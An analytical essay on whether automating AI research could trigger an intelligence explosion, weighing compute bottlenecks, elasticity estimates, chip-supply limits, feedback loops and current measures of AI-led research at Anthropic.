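The industrial studies also count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a model in which only the quantity of labour matters absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. The importance of ability helps Davidson's case if AI systems become more able during the explosion. But if better algorithms mostly let the same chips run more mediocre researchers, it weakens the case for an explosion, because a very large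 workforce would then count for much less.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implied by low values of ρ hard to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible. Those limits would exclude nearly all the estimates from other industries and leave ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His range is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, so it gives someone with a different intuition little reason to change their mind.

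His most important argument, by his own rough ranking, is that the formula assumes research moves only as fast as its slowest part, while a company may need only one of several routes to work. The company might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better tools around a finished model, or have models generate their own training data. Computing power would hold it back only if every one of these routes ran short of it.

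Davidson says that, within his preferred range, computing power makes little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. The formula supports this for the first tenfold increase but not much further. With ten times the labour, the pace is 2.8 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times if ρ is 0. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 10 and 32, and with a hundred thousand times they are 20 and 316.

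### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Davidson also questions whether experiments are a fixed input. When a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and the ceiling would rise with them.

A sceptic can answer that tests at last year's level of capability say little about next year's model. On this view the useful experiments are the "near-frontier" ones, which Davidson takes to be those using 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If C is the laboratory's total computing over some period and F is the compute of its largest run, the number it can afford is

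E = 100 × C / F.

The imaginary fleet of a million H100s performs 3.1e27 FLOP in 90 days. If the company's largest training run is the size of Grok 4's, about 5e26 FLOP, the fleet can run 620 near-frontier experiments in that time, each using 1% as much compute as the largest run. Doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the next model better with the same compute, but a 1% experiment still takes 5e24 FLOP, so the number stays at 620. If the company instead made its largest run five times bigger, the number would fall to 124, and that run alone would use four fifths of the fleet's compute for the 90 days.

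Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate, which gives the sceptics some historical support. A reader objected in a forum discussion of the article that researchers had first found the three largest advances it covers in tiny experiments of about 1e19 FLOP. These included the Transformer, whose original version took about that much computing power to train, and the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The reader argued that the important question is whether careful analysis of small tests can predict which ideas will work in large models, even if the gains look modest at small scale.

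The example fleet could run about 300 million tests of that size in 90 days. But the company must still decide which of a thousand promising ideas to include in an expensive training run, and small tests of the Transformer could not have shown how it would perform at ten million times the scale. The history shows that small experiments can find very good ideas, but it provides less evidence about how many large experiments a company needs before it can rely on those ideas.

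Davidson argues that a strict need for near-frontier experiments would already have slowed the field. Over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. In the forum discussion, a reader replied that the relevant number is how many each laboratory can run. If a laboratory increases all its spending a hundredfold, it can still run as many tests at 0.1% of the size of its largest model as before. Davidson thought the largest runs had also grown faster than the laboratories' own computing power, but he wasn't confident of it. If final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, as estimated, the company could have run roughly a thousand near-frontier experiments that year, even if a single run had used the whole 10%, but nobody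 outside the company knows how many it needed.

Another objection in the same discussion was that companies' chip purchases are hard to explain if ρ is very negative, meaning that computing power and research labour are each nearly useless without the other. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current boom, while research labour has grown by three or four. If ρ were very negative, labour would have become the limit long ago, and companies would have little reason to keep buying chips. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against very negative values. Someone else pointed out that chips had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of them per researcher anyway.

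The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these at each laboratory has changed little, and Davidson guesses that effective research labour has grown only about tenfold in a decade. Even with ρ at −0.4, the formula then gives a pace of 2.4 times the starting level, with a ceiling of about 6. So researchers would still be useful today but would have limited room to increase the pace, which is the version of the sceptical view that fits the record best.

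The discussion tested the near-frontier version with an imaginary company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think a tenth as fast and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. This company would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if slower, weaker researchers reduced progress that much but faster, better ones barely increased it. Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though he doesn't find it decisive.

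Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite the limits on computing power. He defines an explosion as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, and it had recently been doubling about every three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase equals about four years of progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with ρ at zero, gave a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 20% chance of ten. Davidson's range is so wide that his estimate could be either slightly or far lower than those results suggest.

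### Three feedback loops

A company that ran short of computing power could try to get more, which Epoch AI has long considered the more likely way to achieve lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress might slow once hardware stopped improving. Software alone would also have to meet a considerably higher threshold to sustain acceleration than software and hardware together.

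Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data that go into the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they do the semiconductor industry's research and design work, so that factories of the same size produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build and run the factories and extract and transport the raw materials.

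| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | about 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months | about 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

The three researchers call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure for chip technology is based on a long record in which each doubling of hardware research effort has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Designers will get less from mental work alone as they approach physical limits, but past returns were high enough to leave a wide margin for that decline. For chip production, the reasoning is that if robots can build everything needed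 to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

Combining the loops also makes acceleration more likely. The chance is about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. Progress could therefore fail to accelerate on a fixed set of chips and still accelerate later. In one of the paper's scenarios, a software explosion slows down after roughly a thousandfold improvement. Better and more numerous chips then drive slower growth, which eventually becomes extremely fast.

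A single AI company has less control over the feedback loops that are more likely to accelerate. It can run the software loop itself, but the chip technology loop depends on Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Even Google, which designs its TPUs, relies on other companies to manufacture them. An AI developer could sell its automated researchers to these firms, but it would have to wait for their factories and share the results with their other customers.

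### How long the existing supply would last

So far, the leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than chip production because others were using most of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Its later median estimates for the two companies total between 18% and 24%.

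Epoch AI asked what would happen if the two companies started from a 20% share and both quadrupled their computing power each year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's stock tripled. Their share would grow by a factor of 4/3 a year:

20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%, and 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

The share would double in two and a half years and cover most of the world's supply within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and notes that other large developers would use up the remaining supply before then. The five leading laboratories had a combined share of 38% to 51% at the end of 2025. If they all grew at OpenAI's pace, they would need the entire world supply between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

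In practice, supply would get tight before that, because other users have long contracts for much of the rest. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% in 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Once the laboratories could no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, their computing power could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling computing power each year, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, even as computing got cheaper. Epoch AI expected this spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and used perhaps $1 trillion as its starting point for 2027. Doubling every year from there would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. The hyperscalers already spend most of their operating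 profits on the build-out, so Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

This would slow a company down without stopping it. If spending stayed flat and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, a stock that had just tripled would still grow by about 87% in the first year and 60% in the second. Epoch AI doesn't predict a complete halt, since chips would keep improving and companies could go on doing research with the computing power they had. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, had judged that current trends could continue until 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and the automation of research among the most credible reasons for a change of pace. The supply argument therefore counts most against forecasts of acceleration that need several more years of fourfold growth,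 and it doesn't apply to a software explosion on chips that a company already has.

### Whether growth could pay for more chips

If automated research made the whole economy grow faster, that growth could finance the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better algorithms help chip designers and better chips help AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

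In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. Output can't become infinite in a real economy, so the model stops being usable at that point. In the years before that, though, the simulated economy would grow in the way Epoch AI considers necessary for a continued build-out.

In the model Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly. Explosive growth therefore depends heavily on whether the chip industry is willing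 and able to use AI, which an AI developer doesn't control.

The low thresholds depend on an assumption that also matters in the dispute over experiments. The model combines the tasks of people and AI systems with the equivalent of ρ = 0, so tasks that only people can do never cap output. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less and less, and growth would tail off. Davidson and colleagues believe these bottlenecks matter in reality. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks, but the six-year figure comes from a calculation that leaves bottlenecks out. They present the figure as a possibility, and add that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the same point.

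Six years is also short compared with the time needed to expand chip production. New factories take years to build, and the ones that could supply most of the extra chips in such a scenario would need financing before the growth expected to pay for them had happened. Investors would have to believe the forecast early, when they would already be spending about a trillion dollars a year by Epoch AI's figures.

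## Whether more AI researchers can make up for fixed computing power

The sceptics based their estimate of how easily labour can replace computing power on evidence from factories, and Davidson's answer for Forethought relied mostly on judgement. More direct evidence comes from two economists who studied how AI companies divided their money between chips and staff, and from other researchers who studied where past efficiency gains came from and how much computing it took to find them. The results conflict, mainly over whether a company can learn what it needs from small experiments.

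### What the companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume that a company buys whatever mix of chips and staff produces its research most cheaply. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more computing per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity:

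ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace research staff with computing, or computing with staff. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company uses about three times as much computing per employee, so its computing bill falls to about a third of what it was, relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it uses a hundred times as much per employee, and the relative bill grows tenfold. So if a company spends a growing share of its budget on the input that is getting cheaper, it can probably use that input in place of the other.

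Computing's share of the four companies' research spending rose even as computing became far cheaper relative to wages. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The price of an experiment depends on the price of computing and the size of the largest training run. Because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would on something they couldn't replace. This model gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would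 mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

| Version of the estimate | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of computing | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

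Standard errors are in brackets. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors for the main results, 0.66 and 0.42, which allow for guesswork in the data. Even if the true elasticity were two of these larger errors above the estimate of −0.10, it would be only about 0.74. Under the formula used earlier, unlimited labour would then make research about seven times as fast as it is today.

If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips still requires λ to exceed β. If it is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

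The data are limited. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore add up the training compute of each company's known models and assume that research used a third as much, in every company and every year. The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the near-frontier model, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it.

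In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the method gives OpenAI about 1.3e25 FLOP of research compute in 2023 and 2024. That would cost about $30 million, whereas OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research computing in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that understating compute by a constant factor doesn't change the elasticity, as long as the factor is unrelated to prices, though he agreed that the gap should make people less certain of the result. The factor may well be related to prices, because developers became more secretive while computing got cheaper, so the understatement probably grew.

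Another reader doubted that the companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. They guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, even though Anthropic spends more on chips. A company may buy chips because it expects to need them for customers, or get them through a deal with an investor. In those cases, its spending on chips is a poor measure of how useful they are for research.

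The paper contains one test that compares the two models. If the raw-compute model were right, adding the size of the training runs to the equation should not change its estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the raw-compute model, though both models could be wrong.

### If better software also makes experiments cheaper

Both models leave out Davidson's point that better algorithms may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which a commenter raised with Whitfill in the same discussion. If doubling efficiency doubles both researchers and experiments, total research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Progress then accelerates if r exceeds 1. Whitfill said this updated his view. He also worked out that if the efficiency of experiments and the efficiency of AI researchers improve at different rates, and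 the elasticity is low, whichever improves more slowly holds back the other.

The argument also undermined his estimate for raw computing power. If better software makes each experiment cheaper, the effective price of computing fell faster than he and Wu had assumed, so the companies' response to it was weaker than it looked. Assuming that efficiency doubled every eight months, Whitfill recalculated the elasticity as 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper includes the same figure among its checks and describes the results as "qualitatively similar", although 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. Because 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, the data can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The correction matters less than it seems to, because the assumption behind it also makes the elasticity irrelevant.

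None of this changes the near-frontier estimate, since better software doesn't reduce the FLOP that a near-frontier experiment takes. The commenter answered that a company could temporarily stop making its models more capable and study models of a fixed capability with less and less computing power. That would work only if the improvements it found also helped larger, more capable models.

### Improvements that pay off only in large models

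Some of the most valuable improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer, removing or replacing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's own, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

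That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues looked at innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Their main example is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare each token directly with the ones before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

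Extending these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help about equally at every size | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two depend on the scale of training, and they account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. For a small training run of 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

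Part of what people measure as algorithmic progress may come from growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues compare modern transformers with an LSTM as training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The transformers' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year even without new inventions, because each year's model is larger. The advantage would stop growing if training runs stayed the same size.

A company whose computing power stopped growing would keep the gains it already had. It would also get the full benefit, at its current scale, of any new design its automated researchers found. In 2023, for example, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have improved efficiency by a factor of hundreds. Recognising such a design would be harder, because it might look ordinary or even harmful in a small test, and a company can run millions of tests only if they are small. Gundlach and colleagues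 conclude that limits on computing power could make scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

The study's experiments were small, however. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Ho criticises it for extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, since the effect of scale might be different at larger scales. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and the LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study did not test better training data, and it covers developments only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning took up a large part of training. Even with the extrapolation, it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

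### How much computing it took to find past improvements

Most of the papers that introduced good ideas in AI did not describe large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing behind each original paper. The transformer took about 4e19 FLOP, including all the comparison runs, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computing, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and a short run is enough to test them. Some of those still required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware with the peak speed of about 50 H100s.

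Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations a legal limit on computing would have blocked. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have blocked about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both estimates are probably too high, because researchers could have run smaller tests or kept their machines running for longer. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

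By this standard, the imaginary fleet of a million H100s looks more than adequate for now, but the amount of computing used for each innovation has been rising. Excluding innovations that took almost no computing, it grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), much faster than chip performance per dollar. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take about 1e24 FLOP in 2028, and the fleet could carry out about 3,100 projects of that size in 90 days. In 2033, the same fleet could carry out only 30 projects of that year's median size in the same time.

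An intelligence explosion might use up this margin much sooner. If the computing needed for each innovation rises with progress rather than with time, ten years of progress would raise it about 11,000-fold, and one innovation would occupy the whole fleet for about ten months. That is a pessimistic reading. Barnett thinks researchers used more computing at least partly because they had more, in which case the past trend overstates what they needed.

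His figures also leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, later tests of whether an idea still helps in larger models, and everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish. If a company had to run 99 failed projects of the same size for each success, the 3,100 innovations in 90 days would become 31. Leaving out the later tests matters most for the dispute over near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

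### Better training data

Much of the progress may not have come from algorithms. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two designs are not that different.

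He thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers used to train models on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data. A model can also learn from a larger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT while using 3% of the computing, though that figure overstates the savings because it leaves out the computing used to train BERT.

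If data is the main source of progress, a fixed supply of chips may matter less. Automated researchers could write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning without needing a larger training run, and Ho thinks it possible that this alone could produce an intelligence explosion. He also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that depend on scale. But the benefit of better data may also depend on scale, and models need chips to write and check the data.

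These findings have opposite effects on r. Many earlier estimates assumed that efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold each year, the same amount of research produced more progress, and r should be several times higher. But if larger training runs caused much of that progress, research contributed less to it, and r should be lower. Ho knows of no model of an explosion that accounts for the second effect. He has become more doubtful about an explosion, but gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, which is in the 10% to 40% range that Davidson gave for an explosion of the same size.

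### Experiments that could settle the question

Interviews with AI researchers have not narrowed the range much. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports from such interviews that the need to run experiments would probably hold progress back, but that AI labour could learn much more from each experiment. The overall pace might be 2 to 20 times faster. If automation multiplied research labour by 900, the formula used earlier would give a 2-fold speedup at an elasticity of 0.5 and a 20-fold speedup at 0.93. Those elasticities span nearly the whole range that the two sides dispute.

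A randomised trial would be better evidence. Organisers could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to similar research teams, then compare how much each improved the efficiency of a standard model. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. Epoch AI still lists the effect of a compute shortage on researchers as a question for future work.

A trial to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing would need large cuts in computing power. With equal weights on the two, the formula predicts that a tenfold cut would reduce a team's pace to 32% of normal if the elasticity is 1, and to 24% if it is 0.7. Research teams differ so much in skill and luck that the trial would need a great many of them to tell those results apart. A hundredfold cut would reduce the pace to 10% or 4%, a larger proportional difference that would be easier to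 detect. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to keep 60% of their pace after a tenfold cut. If a trial confirmed that, the weight on computing power would be much smaller than the one-half used here.

Cutting computing power is also not quite the same as adding labour. A trial could test the effect of added labour more directly by giving some teams as many AI agents as they wanted and others none, while giving every team the same computing power for experiments. Today's agents can't do everything a researcher does, so if they helped little, the reason might be their weaknesses and not a shortage of chips.

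To deal with scale directly, researchers could also repeat the ablations on much larger models, or test whether the ranking of ideas in small runs predicts their ranking in large ones. They could also hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the data. Gundlach and colleagues' study comes closest so far, but its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Fifty experiments at 1% of Grok 4's training compute would take about 2.5e26 FLOP, more than ten times what it took to train GPT-4. Few organisations outside the leading laboratories could afford that, but the fleet of a million H100s would finish it in about a week.

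## How strong the feedback is today

Most of the evidence so far concerns a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. Their rough estimate, from September 2026, is a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But replacing one of their inputs with another published estimate raises the result above that threshold. They know least about how much a better model speeds up research. Anthropic and OpenAI have published relevant figures, and METR has examined Anthropic from the inside.

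### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces further improvements in algorithms. Research effort, R, here combines staff, experiments and the running of AI researchers. With R in place of labour, the earlier formula for the growth of algorithmic efficiency becomes

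Ȧ/A = k · R^λ · A^(−β).

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains. Let c be the number of index points a model gains when A grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). Let u be the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. R then grows in proportion to A^(u·c), and substituting this gives

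Ȧ/A = k′ · A^(λ·u·c − β).

Progress speeds up by itself if λ·u·c exceeds β. Since r is λ/β, the condition is

r · u · c > 1.

Forethought's condition for fully automated research, that r exceeds 1, is the special case where u·c equals 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assume staff and experimental compute have also grown about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

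They use 6.5 for c, based on a comparison of many models' index scores and training compute. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds 15. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

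To estimate the real value of u, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then disagreed about whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff, surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks), estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points works out at

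4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. In the formula this is a u of 0.087, so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

Even at that strength, a 1% improvement in algorithms would generate enough extra research effort to support another 0.56%, which would support another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and other outside inputs kept growing steadily, feedback would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be with those inputs alone. If they stopped growing, progress would slow.

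### How much the result depends on the inputs

The table changes one input at a time and leaves c at 6.5.

| Change | r | u | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 0.087 | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.18 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | 1.0 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
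| Fourfold productivity, but staff supply only a third of research effort | 1.0 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| The second doubling of productivity took only the last four points | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.13 |

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess. With the other inputs unchanged, the feedback strength, r, exceeds 1 if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year. Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold growth would put r between 0.36 and 2.0, though r would be lower if larger training runs caused some of the measured gains.

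Most of the reasons to doubt the estimate of u suggest that the true value is lower. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, although not all of them were building frontier models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

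Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it covers only people's productivity at their own tasks, and research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff supply a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

u might be higher, mainly because 9% is an average over 16 points. Early coding agents helped little, so much of the gain probably came late. In the table's last row, productivity doubles over the first 12 points and again over the last four, and the loop passes 1. Nobody has published the data needed to check when the gains came.

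The value of c is better measured, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements help mainly in large models, which casts doubt on that assumption. If better algorithms on fixed compute added only half as many points, the loop's strength would fall to 0.28.

The feedback in a loop could also exceed 1 for a while and then weaken. For example, if AI agents can improve only a process that uses half of a training run's compute, even cutting that compute to zero would leave the other half, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary periods of strong feedback "growth spurts". They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster.

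Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on algorithmic progress. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Estimating the loop from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate u without asking staff how productive they feel. Studies from 2023 imply that a model one index point better is worth running about 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, then

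u = γ · S,

where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 and S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The share matters because a better AI researcher adds little to the total if AI researchers are a small part of it.

| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05–0.10 | 0.10–0.20 |
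| 25% | 0.24–0.49 | 0.51–1.02 |
| 50% | 0.49–0.98 | 1.02–2.04 |

The staff survey is hard to reconcile with this method. A u of 0.087 would require S to be at least 29%, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think that running AI researchers still costs little compared with staff and experiments. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the value of γ is out of date. Both are plausible, since γ combines two studies that covered different tasks and generations of models.

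### What the companies report

Anthropic published its first figures on AI-led research in September. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

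More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the company chose the tasks, held the records and published the result. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but some of it could reflect changes in how staff describe or record their work.

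The index measures who does the work, and a high AI share doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose the percentages referred to working time, AI-led tasks took no human time at all, and the 10% of work below level 3 stayed as slow as before. The remaining 64% would have to go more than four times as fast for the staff as a whole to become four times as productive. If it went only twice as fast, the staff would be 2.4 times as productive.

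This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the productivity gain staff reported, as one would expect if writing code had sped up more than the rest of the job.

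Anthropic has also compared its models' judgement with that of its researchers. Judgement may be harder to automate than coding. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that the models are beginning to help choose what to try next, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

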